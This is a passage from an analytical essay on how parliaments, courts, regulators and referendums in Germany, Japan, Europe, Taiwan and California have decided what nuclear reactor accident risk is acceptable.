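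### The Bundestag votes on one reactor

Parliament soon took a larger role than the court had required. On December 14, 1978, six days after the court published its ruling, the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, voted to continue building Kalkar. Six members of the Free Democrats, the junior party in the governing coalition, had planned to vote against it. According to Marth, they abstained after three of their party's ministers threatened to resign if the six voted no. The Bundestag also required that it vote again before the reactor could start.

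Parliament appointed a study commission of seven members of parliament and eight experts to prepare the second vote. The commission decided that Kalkar must be at least as safe as a modern pressurized water reactor, and it used the Biblis B plant for comparison. This standard came closer to specifying a level of risk than anything in the Atomic Energy Act, but the acceptable level was still undefined because parliament had never set one for Biblis.

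Much of the commission's work concerned an accident peculiar to fast reactors. If the fuel melts, it can slump into a denser mass, which speeds up the chain reaction until the core blows itself apart. The designers had planned for an explosion with a mechanical energy of up to 370 megajoules, about the energy of 90 kilograms of TNT. The commission ordered two studies:

- The Karlsruhe research center, where the breeder project had started, reviewed the scientific literature. It concluded that an explosion above 370 megajoules was impossible for all practical purposes.
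- GRS, a reactor safety organization, compared the risks of Kalkar and Biblis B. To estimate the chance of exceeding 370 megajoules, it asked fifteen leading experts and institutions for their assessments.

GRS found that even the worst accident at Kalkar would not give anyone a dose high enough to kill them quickly, whereas an earlier German study had put the maximum for a pressurized water reactor at 14,500 prompt deaths. A parallel group of critics under the physicist Jochen Benecke also expected fewer prompt deaths from the breeder, but more cancers and other late effects and a larger contaminated area. They gave no probabilities, so the commission could not calculate a risk from their work, and most of its members thought the work unsound. Marth says their results came close to GRS's after correction for their most pessimistic assumptions, such as that people would take in ten times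 as much plutonium.

The comparison therefore rested partly on a poll of experts about an explosion that none of them had observed at this scale. It may still be useful, but expert opinion is much weaker evidence than the failure records that engineers can use for pumps.

In September 1982 the commission voted 11 to 5 to let the reactor start. It said the risk was in "the same bandwidth" as that of the light water reactors already running. On December 3 the Bundestag lifted its condition by a clear majority. Elected members had voted on the risk of a specific reactor, with a comparison to other reactors available to them. British MPs never held such a vote on Sizewell B.

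### A state that would not license the reactor

After the vote, the reactor still needed a state license to start, because Germany's federal states issue nuclear licenses on the federal government's behalf. Kalkar is in North Rhine-Westphalia, whose Social Democratic government had granted most of the permits. The party lost power nationally in 1982 and gradually turned against nuclear energy. In May 1985 it won another absolute majority in the state, and the builders formally completed the plant the same month.

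After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the state's economics minister, Reimut Jochimsen, announced that he could no longer give Kalkar the favorable overall assessment that any further permit required. He cited similarities with the Soviet reactor, doubts about the explosion analyses, and faults during testing, including a sodium fire and leaking tanks. In 1987 he said he intended to refuse permission to store fuel at the site. The plant never received an operating license.

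The federal government's reactor safety committee found that the Kalkar and Chernobyl reactors differed in nearly every important respect. The head of the inspectorate that advised the state on Kalkar wrote that starting the reactor had become a political decision rather than a technical one. In April 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, ordered the state to follow his view of the case and to stop commissioning reports that compared Kalkar with Chernobyl. The state sued, arguing that he had exceeded his authority, according to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*.

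The Constitutional Court rejected the state's case in May 1990. It held that the federal minister may take over the substance of any nuclear licensing decision. The state must then carry out his instructions even if it considers them unlawful, unless he demands something absolutely irresponsible. In 1978 the court had left the acceptable level of residual risk to the executive, and the 1990 ruling established that the federal minister makes the final decision within the executive.

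This authority proved hard to use because the state still dealt with the applicants and controlled the pace of the work. State officials kept reopening settled points and ordering new expert reports, a technique the newspaper *Die Zeit* called "kalkarization". Construction costs rose from about DM 1.5 billion to DM 6.5 billion, and keeping the finished plant in working order cost another DM 105 million a year. The federal research ministry and the companies stopped paying in March 1991, which the ministry blamed on the state, and the site is now an amusement park.

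Marth presents this as political obstruction under a legal pretext. There is evidence for that, but the state government had also won an election, and the 1978 ruling required every branch of government to watch for new dangers. It was reasonable to ask for a new assessment after Chernobyl. The stronger complaint is that the state never had to prove its case. The Bundestag did not reverse its 1982 vote, and no court found Kalkar too dangerous. With a stated limit on risk, the state would have had to show that the reactor exceeded it, and Töpfer that it did not.

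### The 2016 judgment

Parliament passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. It gave each existing reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce but no closing date. In the autumn of 2010 a new majority increased these amounts, which extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. In July 2011, in response to the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament withdrew the extension and set a final closing date for each reactor. Several energy companies complained to the Constitutional Court that these changes violated their property rights.

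The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The court held that parliament could use Fukushima as an occasion to speed up the phase-out "even without any new findings as to dangers". The law did not depend on showing that German plants lacked the required precautions. Parliament therefore chose to end what was largely residual risk. Citizens had to bear that risk for as long as parliament allowed nuclear power, but the companies had no right to insist that parliament keep allowing it.

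This is consistent with the 1978 ruling, which treated the use of nuclear power as a political choice for which there were no legal criteria. It also means parliament can change its mind about what risk is acceptable even if the calculated risk stays the same. Voters who think the calculations leave out something important will welcome that freedom. The drawback is that parliament does not have to show that its decision will make the country safer, which is doubtful if coal plants replace some of the nuclear electricity.

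The judges did require parliament to provide a remedy for the companies' financial losses, because two of them could no longer use up substantial parts of their 2002 allowances and some companies had invested in their plants counting on the 2010 extension. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion. The last three German reactors shut down in April 2023.

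## Japan's regulators before and after Fukushima

Japan separated nuclear safety regulation from nuclear promotion in 2012, 38 years after the United States did and eighteen months after three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. Until then, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated power reactors, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted them. Officials routinely moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office double-checked NISA's reviews, but it had a small staff and could not give orders to utilities.

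### The draft goals of 2003

In 2003 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission published draft safety goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from an accident should be no more than about 1 in a million a year, with the same figure for fatal cancer. The prompt death figure is twice what the American goals allow, and the cancer figure is half. In 2006 the panel added frequencies for the plant itself, about 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for containment failure. According to a summary from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the draft left out contaminated land because the harm was hard to quantify and nobody had worked out what level to aim for.

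The Commission never formally adopted the goals. *Development and application of nuclear safety goals in Japan*, a study by the electricity industry's research institute, is based on interviews with experts who helped write the goals. These experts had hoped to use them to loosen rigid rules, gain experience with risk assessment and talk to the public about risk. In practice, people used the goals to argue that the plants were already safe enough. The study also found that the industry concentrated on failures inside the plant, neglected external hazards such as earthquakes, and was reluctant to publish its results for fear of how people would react.

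The neglect of external hazards mattered a great deal at Fukushima. In 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters estimated a 20 percent chance that a large tsunami earthquake would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years. For any particular stretch, the chance was about 6 percent, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. If only one in ten such earthquakes off Fukushima flooded the plant and melted a core, this hazard alone would cause core damage about once in 5,000 years, twice the frequency in the draft goals. The headquarters had little confidence in its estimate, and many specialists disputed it, but omitting the hazard from an assessment effectively sets its frequency at zero.

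### What the parliamentary investigation found

The tsunami of March 11, 2011 rose about 14 meters at the plant, where the main buildings stood 10 meters above the sea. It flooded the backup generators and the switchboards that distributed their power. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, and gave it power to demand documents. The commission reported in July 2012.

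Kurokawa's commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and called the accident "manmade". According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave the company no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated a possible wave of 15.7 meters, but its managers asked for more study instead of building defenses. The company told NISA about that figure four days before the accident.

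The Nuclear Safety Commission had also told utilities they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, because the probability was small. It then asked the utilities to write the justification. Kurokawa's commission described this relationship as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and attributed it to the regulators' lack of expertise. Unlike the American AEC, which had overridden its own specialists' doubts, NISA had too few specialists to challenge a better-informed utility.

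Japanese courts have been less sure that the regulator could have prevented the accident. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable to evacuees, because a seawall designed for the forecast tsunami would probably not have stopped the much larger one that came. In March 2025 it upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives. Both rulings concern legal liability, which requires proof of what a particular order would have achieved or what a person could have foreseen, but a regulator can require watertight doors or spare generators on much weaker evidence.

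### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet abolished both safety bodies and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened on September 19, 2012. The prime minister appoints its chairman and four other commissioners with the consent of both houses. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, and the law restricts its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) treats the old regulatory system's failure as one of the main causes of the accident.

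On April 10, 2013, the NRA's commissioners agreed at a meeting to use the old draft as the basis for their own safety goals. They added a limit on the release of caesium-137, which contaminates land for decades. The combined figures are:

| Measure | Highest frequency or risk, per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbor's risk of prompt death | about 1 in 1 million | 2003 |
| A neighbor's risk of fatal cancer | about 1 in 1 million | 2003 |
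| Core damage | about 1 in 10,000 | 2006 |
| Containment failure | about 1 in 100,000 | 2006 |
| Release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 | about 1 in 1 million | 2013 |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second. Fukushima released roughly 10,000 terabecquerels of caesium-137, so the limit applies to accidents about a hundredth as large. If all 33 of Japan's remaining reactors were exactly at the limit, the country could expect a release of that size about once in 30,000 years. The limit excludes releases caused by terrorism.

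The caesium limit addresses land contamination, which the American commissioners left out of their safety goals in 1986. Radiation from Fukushima killed few people, if any, but the evacuation displaced more than 150,000.

The Diet created the NRA and approved its members, but it did not vote on any of these figures. The commissioners set the goals by agreement among themselves, without a statute or regulation. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) still describes the caesium limit as interim and the formal adoption of safety goals as under discussion. An NRA study team met thirteen times in 2020 and 2021 without settling the matter. Toyoshi Fuketa, a former NRA chairman, defines a safety goal partly as the level of risk for which one seeks acceptance when justifying the use of nuclear power (2025 lecture *安全目標を巡る議論について*, "On the debate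 over safety goals"), but the NRA has not yet sought that acceptance from anyone outside the agency.

The legally binding part of the reform is a set of technical requirements that took effect in July 2013. They cover earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and existing reactors had to meet them before restarting. The Diet also gave the NRA power to stop a reactor that does not meet new standards. Zheng and colleagues note that this power is not subject to a cost test like the one the United States applies to improvements beyond adequate protection. When geologists found that the dormant volcano Mount Daisen might produce more ash than designers had assumed, the NRA ordered Kansai Electric to revise its plans.

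In 2024 the NRA rejected a reactor for the first time under the new rules, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath Tsuruga 2. In 2023, however, the Diet had moved the limit on how long reactors may run from the safety law to one that the industry ministry administers. One of the five commissioners voted against the NRA's accompanying plan for inspecting old reactors.

### The courts and socially accepted risk

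Before Fukushima, the leading case on nuclear licensing concerned the Ikata plant. Residents argued that the constitution required the law to let them take part in licensing, to make the documents public and to set clear, quantitative safety criteria. The Supreme Court of Japan rejected all three demands in its *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992). The judges thought that writing detailed criteria into law would be difficult, and inappropriate because science keeps advancing. German judges had defended their Atomic Energy Act for the same reason.

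The court told judges to examine the expert review instead of assessing the reactor's safety themselves. A permit is illegal if, by current scientific standards, the criteria were unreasonable or the reviewers made errors that "cannot be overlooked". Residents bear the main burden of proof, but because the government holds the documents, it must first show that its review was reasonable. Otherwise, the court presumes the review was unreasonable. The judges said licensing is meant to ensure that a serious disaster would not happen "by any chance". Taken literally, that means zero risk, but their test does not require anyone to state how likely a disaster still is.

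Residents can also sue the company for an injunction on the ground that the reactor threatens their lives. Judges in these cases have sometimes had to ask what risk society accepts. In 2016 the Fukuoka High Court let the Sendai reactors run although it doubted that anyone could predict a catastrophic volcanic eruption. It reasoned that Japanese society disregards such eruptions in almost everything else it builds because they are so rare.

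In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3, the first time a Japanese high court had halted a nuclear plant, according to CNIC's *Hiroshima High Court's ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant Unit*. The case concerned Mount Aso, a volcano 130 kilometers from the plant that erupted catastrophically 90,000 years ago. The judges accepted that society mostly ignores this danger, but they would not relax the requirement in the NRA's guide that the company show the chance of such an eruption was sufficiently small. Another panel of the same court reversed the order in September 2018, largely because most people did not regard such an eruption as a problem.

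This argument has the same weakness as revealed preference. People may ignore an eruption because they can do nothing about it, but they can choose not to put a reactor in its path. On the other hand, an eruption that buried Ikata would kill most of the people nearby, so the reactor would mainly add to the danger for those farther away.

The Hiroshima court stopped Ikata 3 again in January 2020 and let it restart in March 2021. World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors* (2021) reports that the Mito District Court ordered Tokai 2 to stay shut the same day as the March ruling. More than 900,000 people live within 30 kilometers of Tokai, and the court found the evacuation plans inadequate.

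Recent rulings have favored the operators. In February 2026 a court in Iwakuni rejected a petition by 162 residents against Ikata 3, finding no "concrete danger" to their lives (Jiji Press, *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor*). In July a Kyoto court rejected a suit against the Ohi plant by some 3,400 people, who had challenged its foundations and evacuation plans (Jiji Press, *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant*).

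The most important reversal also concerned Ohi. In 2020 the Osaka District Court revoked the NRA's permit because Kansai Electric had estimated earthquakes from average values without allowing for stronger ones, and the NRA had not checked this properly. In May 2026 the Osaka High Court restored the permit, according to Washinmura's *First Post-Fukushima Permit Revocation Overturned* (2026). The high court applied the 1992 test and found no significant error in the review.

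Deferring to the NRA's experts is safe only if the data they receive is reliable. In January 2026 Chubu Electric disclosed that its staff might have selected earthquake data improperly for the review of its Hamaoka plant. The company withdrew its applications to restart two reactors there after outside lawyers investigated, as Japan Today reports in *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*.

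Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By February 2026, companies had restarted 14 of the 33 that remained, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). This year TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, its first reactor to return to service since the disaster. The governor of Niigata had consented and the prefectural assembly had backed him, although no law required their approval. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that a construction problem has delayed a second reactor there.

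### Predicted and observed accidents

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years. In that time cores have melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or in five reactors if each of the three at Fukushima counts separately:

| What one counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400 |
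| Reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 1,800 |

The ranges assume that accidents happen independently. The reactors at Fukushima did not fail independently, so the second range is too narrow. Both counts also leave out accidents where a small part of the fuel melted, such as the one in 1966 at the breeder reactor near Detroit.

Both observed rates are higher than 1 in 10,000, the American benchmark that Japan also adopted, but the evidence that the true rate exceeds the benchmark is weak. If the world's reactors had exactly met it, they would have had 2.1 accidents on average by now, with a 35 percent chance of three or more. The record is much harder to reconcile with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would make the chance of three or more accidents about 1 in 760.

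Japanese utilities now estimate core damage frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, according to Zheng and colleagues. Past accidents do not disprove those estimates, which describe modified plants in one country. An accident rate averaged over all reactors is a poor estimate for any one of them. Chernobyl's reactor was of a type Western countries never licensed, and operators everywhere changed their training after Three Mile Island. Fukushima Daiichi was unusually exposed, and the Japanese plants that have restarted have better flood protection and more sources of emergency power.

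This defense is weak because it could be made after any accident. The damaged reactor will always have some feature that others lack, and that feature can be used to exclude the reactor from the count. It is also too early to tell from the record whether the lessons worked. The world's reactors have run for about 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without a core melting, but there would be about a 40 percent chance of that even if the old rate of one core melt per 7,000 reactor-years still applied.

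Critics of risk assessment complain more specifically that it omits the kinds of failure that actually happen. The tsunami disabled generators that a calculation could have treated as independent, like the two pumps that share an electricity supply. The regulator had also asked the utilities to explain why they need not prepare for a blackout, and no event tree included that kind of failure. Better models can include more floods and shared causes of failure, but it is hard to see how an analyst would assign a probability to the regulator's failure.

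Some of the new estimates raise the same suspicion. Zheng and colleagues report that utilities estimate the risk of an accident from particular external events, including earthquakes and tsunamis, at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion per reactor-year. The lowest figure implies one accident per reactor every 10 billion years, about twice the age of the Earth. The NRA comments on these assessments but does not rigorously verify them.

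The plants' estimated risk already meets the 1 in 10,000 goal, so Zheng and colleagues want each utility to set a target below its own current estimate, commit to physical improvements and repeat the exercise every ten years. This would keep utilities from stopping once they had met an easy goal. But it would also reward a utility for starting with a high estimate, so the NRA would need enough specialists to check the calculations, expertise that NISA lacked.

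## National votes on nuclear power

A referendum lets the people who would live with a reactor's risk accept or refuse it themselves. Voters have stopped a finished plant, frozen construction and approved new reactors. None of the ballots described here included an accident probability, so voters decided whether to have reactors but did not decide how safe they had to be.

The table lists the votes outside Switzerland, which has held nine of its own since 1979.

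| Vote | What voters decided | Turnout | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether to start the Zwentendorf plant | 64% | 50.5% no | Binding |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three phase-out plans to follow | 76% | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7%, with 3.3% blank | Advisory |
| Italy, November 1987 | Whether to repeal three provisions that helped nuclear power | 65% | 72% to 81% yes | Binding |
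| Lithuania, October 2008 | Whether to keep the Ignalina plant running | 48% | 91% yes, but invalid | Advisory |
| Italy, June 2011 | Whether to repeal the law allowing new plants | 55% | 94% yes | Binding |
| Lithuania, October 2012 | Whether to build a new plant | 53% | 65% no | Advisory |
| Taiwan, November 2018 | Whether to repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all reactors | 55% | 59% yes | Binding |
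| Taiwan, December 2021 | Whether to finish and start a fourth plant | 41% | 53% no | Binding if passed |
| Kazakhstan, October 2024 | Whether to build a plant | 64% | 71% yes | Binding |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Whether to restart the Maanshan plant if the regulator finds it safe | 30% | 74% yes, but too few votes | Binding if passed |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Whether to abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 63% | 62% yes (preliminary) | A mandate that repeals no law by itself |

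### Austria rejects a finished plant

By 1978 Austria had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 40 kilometers from Vienna. In July parliament passed a law to start it, subject to a referendum. On November 5 voters rejected the law by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709. The plant would have opened if 15,035 people, less than half a percent of those who cast a valid vote, had switched sides.

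Party politics could easily explain such a small margin. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, had hinted that he would resign if he lost. This gave supporters of the conservative People's Party, many of whom favored nuclear power, a reason to vote no, and Social Democrats with doubts about the reactor a reason to vote yes. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority six months later.

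The regional results also suggest that voters were not judging the danger to themselves. Vienna approved the plant, while Vorarlberg, the state farthest from it, rejected it by more than five to one. People in Vorarlberg had been campaigning against a Swiss reactor planned just across the Rhine.

Still, Austrian voters rejected a plant that its owners had already paid for, which Justice Douglas had expected no agency to do. In December 1978 parliament prohibited nuclear power unless voters approved it in another referendum, and in 1999 it added a ban to the constitution. Austria has since objected to Czech and British plants.

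### Sweden's three ways to phase out

Sweden's Social Democrats agreed to a referendum a week after the accident at Three Mile Island. Parliament wrote the three options:

- Option 1 let Sweden use up to twelve reactors, counting those already running, finished or under construction, and then phase them out as its need for electricity allowed. Safety would determine the order in which they closed.
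- Option 2 had the same text on reactors but added energy saving and public ownership of major power plants.
- Option 3 rejected any more reactors and required the six then running to close within ten years.

The options differed in risk by a factor of about five, a comparison that did not appear on the ballot. Twelve reactors running for 25 years each, the lifetime planners then assumed, make 300 reactor-years. Six reactors running for at most ten more years make at most 60. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of core damage is about 3 percent in the first case and at most 0.6 percent in the second.

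Sweden's 1980 referendum gave voters no option to keep nuclear power permanently. Almost 97 percent voted for a phase-out, because the only alternative was a blank ballot. But 58 percent chose one of the two options that let the number of running reactors double first, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both claim to have won.

Sweden's parliament interpreted the result of the 1980 referendum as a duty to close every reactor by 2010. But in June 2010 it voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and in 2023 it removed the limit of ten reactors. It did not hold a second referendum on either change. Six of the country's original twelve reactors are still running.

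### Italy votes after two accidents

Italian voters can repeal a law in a referendum, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. In November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, they removed a ministerial committee's power to choose sites for nuclear plants when regions failed to do so. They also ended payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants, and stopped the state electricity company from joining nuclear projects abroad. None of the three questions was about closing a plant, but the government treated the results as a rejection of nuclear power and had closed all of Italy's reactors by 1990.

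Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear power back to Italy. Opponents had already collected the signatures for a repeal referendum when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. That spring the government suspended its nuclear program to try to avoid the vote, and Berlusconi said publicly that he hoped to return to nuclear power once public opinion had calmed down. Italy's highest appeal court let the referendum proceed against the amended law, and in June 2011, 94 percent of voters chose repeal.

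Voters were right to consider Fukushima, because it was evidence about reactor risk. It raised the observed rate of core-melt accidents by half, from about one in 7,250 reactor-years to one in 4,800. But fifteen years without another core melt have since brought the rate back to about one in 7,000. A decision about plants that might run for sixty years should depend much less on whether an accident has just happened.

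Italy's parliament can bring back a law that voters have repealed, but only if political or factual circumstances have changed. The Constitutional Court held this in 2012, when it struck down a law restoring rules on local public services that voters had repealed on the same day as the nuclear law. After fifteen years, the government can plausibly claim that circumstances have changed, and in 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again.

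### Switzerland's repeated votes

In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment, and 50,000 can force one on a law that parliament has passed. An amendment needs a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's member states. The ballot names the proposal and voters accept or reject it.

| Vote | Proposal | Turnout | Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | Require local voters' consent for new plants | 50% | 49% | Rejected |
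| May 1979 | Tighten licensing and require proof that a plant is needed | 38% | 69% | Accepted |
| September 1984 | Ban further plants | 42% | 45% | Rejected |
| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 40% | 47% | Rejected |
| September 1990 | Freeze construction for ten years | 40% | 55% | Accepted |
| May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 50% | 34% | Rejected |
| May 2003 | Extend the freeze | 50% | 42% | Rejected |
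| November 2016 | Close reactors after 45 years at most | 45% | 46% | Rejected |
| May 2017 | Adopt an energy law that bans new plants | 43% | 58% | Accepted |

The first proposal, put to Swiss voters in February 1979, came closest to letting the people most exposed to the risk decide. A new plant would have needed the consent of voters in its own and neighboring municipalities, and in every canton within 30 kilometers. Existing plants would have had to get a new license within three years or close, according to the Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 18. Februar 1979*, the Swiss government's booklet for voters. But plants running or under construction by June 1975 would not have needed local consent.

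Hirter (1978) pointed out that the initiative did not ban nuclear plants, but required a voting procedure that would make them hard to build. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had to vote yes. Menzi (2010), in *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*, describes confusion among voters and attributes the initiative's narrow defeat to chance. The Three Mile Island accident happened less than six weeks later, and the initiative might have won a majority if the vote had come after it.

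The later votes partly support the idea that people vote according to mood. Support for a phase-out was 47 percent in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, 34 percent in 2003 and 46 percent five years after Fukushima. But the majority rejected it every time. In 1990, voters also chose to halt new reactors on the same day that they chose to keep the existing ones. Repeated votes on a subject can give a more precise answer than a single vote.

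The 2017 Swiss law combined the ban on new plants with support for renewable energy and efficiency, so voters could not accept one without the other. *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants* (Dönmez, 2026) reports that existing plants could keep running as long as they remained safe. The regulator decides what "safe" means in practice.

In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban on new nuclear plants. More than 125,000 people signed a petition for a referendum on that decision, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants*. Opponents of lifting the ban say the public already made its position clear in votes in 2017, 2023 and 2024. Only the 2017 vote was about banning plants, and the other two were on laws about climate protection and electricity supply. The referendum will be held on February 28, 2027, according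 to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

A vote to lift the ban would not approve a reactor. Citizens could also demand a referendum on the general license for any new plant. By then they would know the plant's site and type, and could have an estimate of its accident risk. The electricity companies Axpo and Alpiq have no plans to build a plant. In *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*, Michel (2026) writes that a new one is unlikely to run before 2045.

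### Turnout rules in Lithuania and Taiwan

In 2008, 91 percent of those voting in a Lithuanian referendum backed keeping the Ignalina plant open, but the result was invalid because turnout was below half. The plant's remaining reactor was the same type as Chernobyl's, and Lithuania had promised to close it as part of joining the European Union. In 2012, 65 percent of voters rejected a new plant with a more modern design, and the government eventually shelved the project.

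If accident risk had been voters' main concern, one would expect them to have opposed keeping Ignalina open and supported the new plant. Fukushima happened between the two votes, but so did other changes, and the results don't show why people voted as they did. Cost probably mattered too, since Ignalina already existed and produced cheap electricity, while a new plant would have cost billions of euros.

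A minimum turnout can also give opponents of a proposal a reason to stay at home. Suppose the minimum is 50 percent, and 45 percent of the electorate supports the proposal while 20 percent opposes it. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 65 percent and the proposal passes. If the opponents abstain, turnout falls to 45 percent and it fails. Italy's rule creates this incentive, but in 2011 the yes voters alone were just over half of the electorate, so opponents could not have changed the result by abstaining.

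In Taiwan, a referendum passes only if the yes votes outnumber the no votes and equal at least a quarter of the electorate. In August 2025 voters decided whether the Maanshan plant should continue to operate once the authorities had confirmed "that there are no safety concerns". This wording left the safety judgment to the regulator. Almost three quarters of valid votes were in favor, as World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* reports, but these votes came from only about 22 percent of the electorate. The Japan Times' *Failed nuclear power vote adds to Taiwan's energy conundrum* (2025) puts the shortfall at roughly 650,000 votes.

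Taiwan held the next vote on November 28, 2026, alongside local elections, after a change in the law allowed the two to be combined again. According to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026), turnout more than doubled to 62.79 percent. Voters decided whether they supported "the government's use of nuclear power to revitalise the economy" in order to end the nuclear-free policy. Preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) show 7,434,677 votes in favor and 4,557,768 against. The yes share of valid votes was lower than in 2025, but the referendum passed because many more people voted.

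The wording of the 2026 referendum mentioned the economy but not safety. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, said in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) that he had barely seen the issue discussed during the campaign. He thought the opposition Kuomintang had used it to get its supporters to vote in the local elections. Two weeks before the 2025 vote, a poll of 1,079 adults reported by Taiwan News found that 31.3 percent did not know it was coming.

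The government's next step is uncertain. It says it respects the result, but it still requires proof of safety, a solution for nuclear waste and "social consensus". It also cites a 2002 environmental law with the goal of a nuclear-free homeland, according to ABC Color's *El Gobierno taiwanés pide "debate racional" con oposición* (2026). The nuclear regulator approved a plan for restarting Maanshan in September, but the plant must still pass further safety assessments.

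Taiwan's 2018 referendum shows that a binding vote can have little effect when the government disagrees with it. Voters chose to repeal the legal requirement to close all reactors by 2025, and the government removed it from the law. Two months after the vote, the economy minister ruled out any reactor extensions or restarts, citing practical conditions and strong public objection. The last reactor closed in May 2025, the year set by the repealed deadline.

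### California and the limits of state power

In June 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, an initiative that would have asked state legislators to judge reactor safety. It would have stopped new nuclear plants and gradually reduced the output of existing ones unless two conditions were met. Accident victims had to be eligible for full compensation, without the liability limit in federal law, and each house of the legislature had to confirm by a two-thirds vote that the safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. The legislators were to rely on tests of similar systems in actual operation.

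The initiative did not set an acceptable accident frequency, so each legislator would have had to decide what was safe enough. Tests could have shown whether emergency cooling worked, but not that a severe accident was as rare as 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. A third of either house could also have blocked nuclear power by withholding its votes. Still, voters would have known which elected politicians had accepted the risk. They rejected the initiative by about two to one, and six other states rejected similar proposals that November.

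Shortly before the vote, California's legislature had passed a milder law that barred new plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities challenged the law, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that Congress had given the federal government control of radiological safety but left states to decide whether they needed a plant and could afford it. California said it feared that unsolved waste problems would make nuclear power unreliable and expensive, and the Court accepted this as an economic reason for the law.

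The Court added that a state could not ban construction because of safety concerns. Proposition 15 was openly about safety, so it probably would not have survived a challenge if voters had passed it. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state should also be free to refuse nuclear plants out of fear of accidents.

Deciding how to build a reactor safely is different from deciding whether to accept the risk that remains. There is a good argument for one national standard on how to build reactors, since fifty sets of state engineering rules would make them harder to build and perhaps no safer. But the ruling also limits how states can decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A state can refuse a reactor because it costs too much, but not because an accident might force a million people from their homes. This gives legislators a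 reason to describe a safety worry as an economic one.

### What a vote can authorize

Supporters of referendums can argue that nobody has the right to impose a catastrophic risk on people without asking them. A general election is a poor substitute because it covers many other issues. Regulators and ministers may also have careers or budgets that depend on approving plants, whereas most voters do not.

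However, a majority vote does not mean that everyone exposed to the risk has consented. Neighbors who vote no still have to live with the plant, and children, future residents and people across the border have no vote. The Swiss proposal of 1979 would have protected people near a plant by giving them more control, but it would also have let a single canton block electricity that the whole country needed.

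Consent also requires a fair choice. In Kazakhstan, 71 percent of voters approved building a nuclear power plant, a high figure for a country where Soviet nuclear tests had harmed many people. But before the vote, the authorities refused to allow protests and police detained opponents. Voters also did not know who would build the plant. The government chose Russia's Rosatom the following year and has since planned more plants without another referendum.

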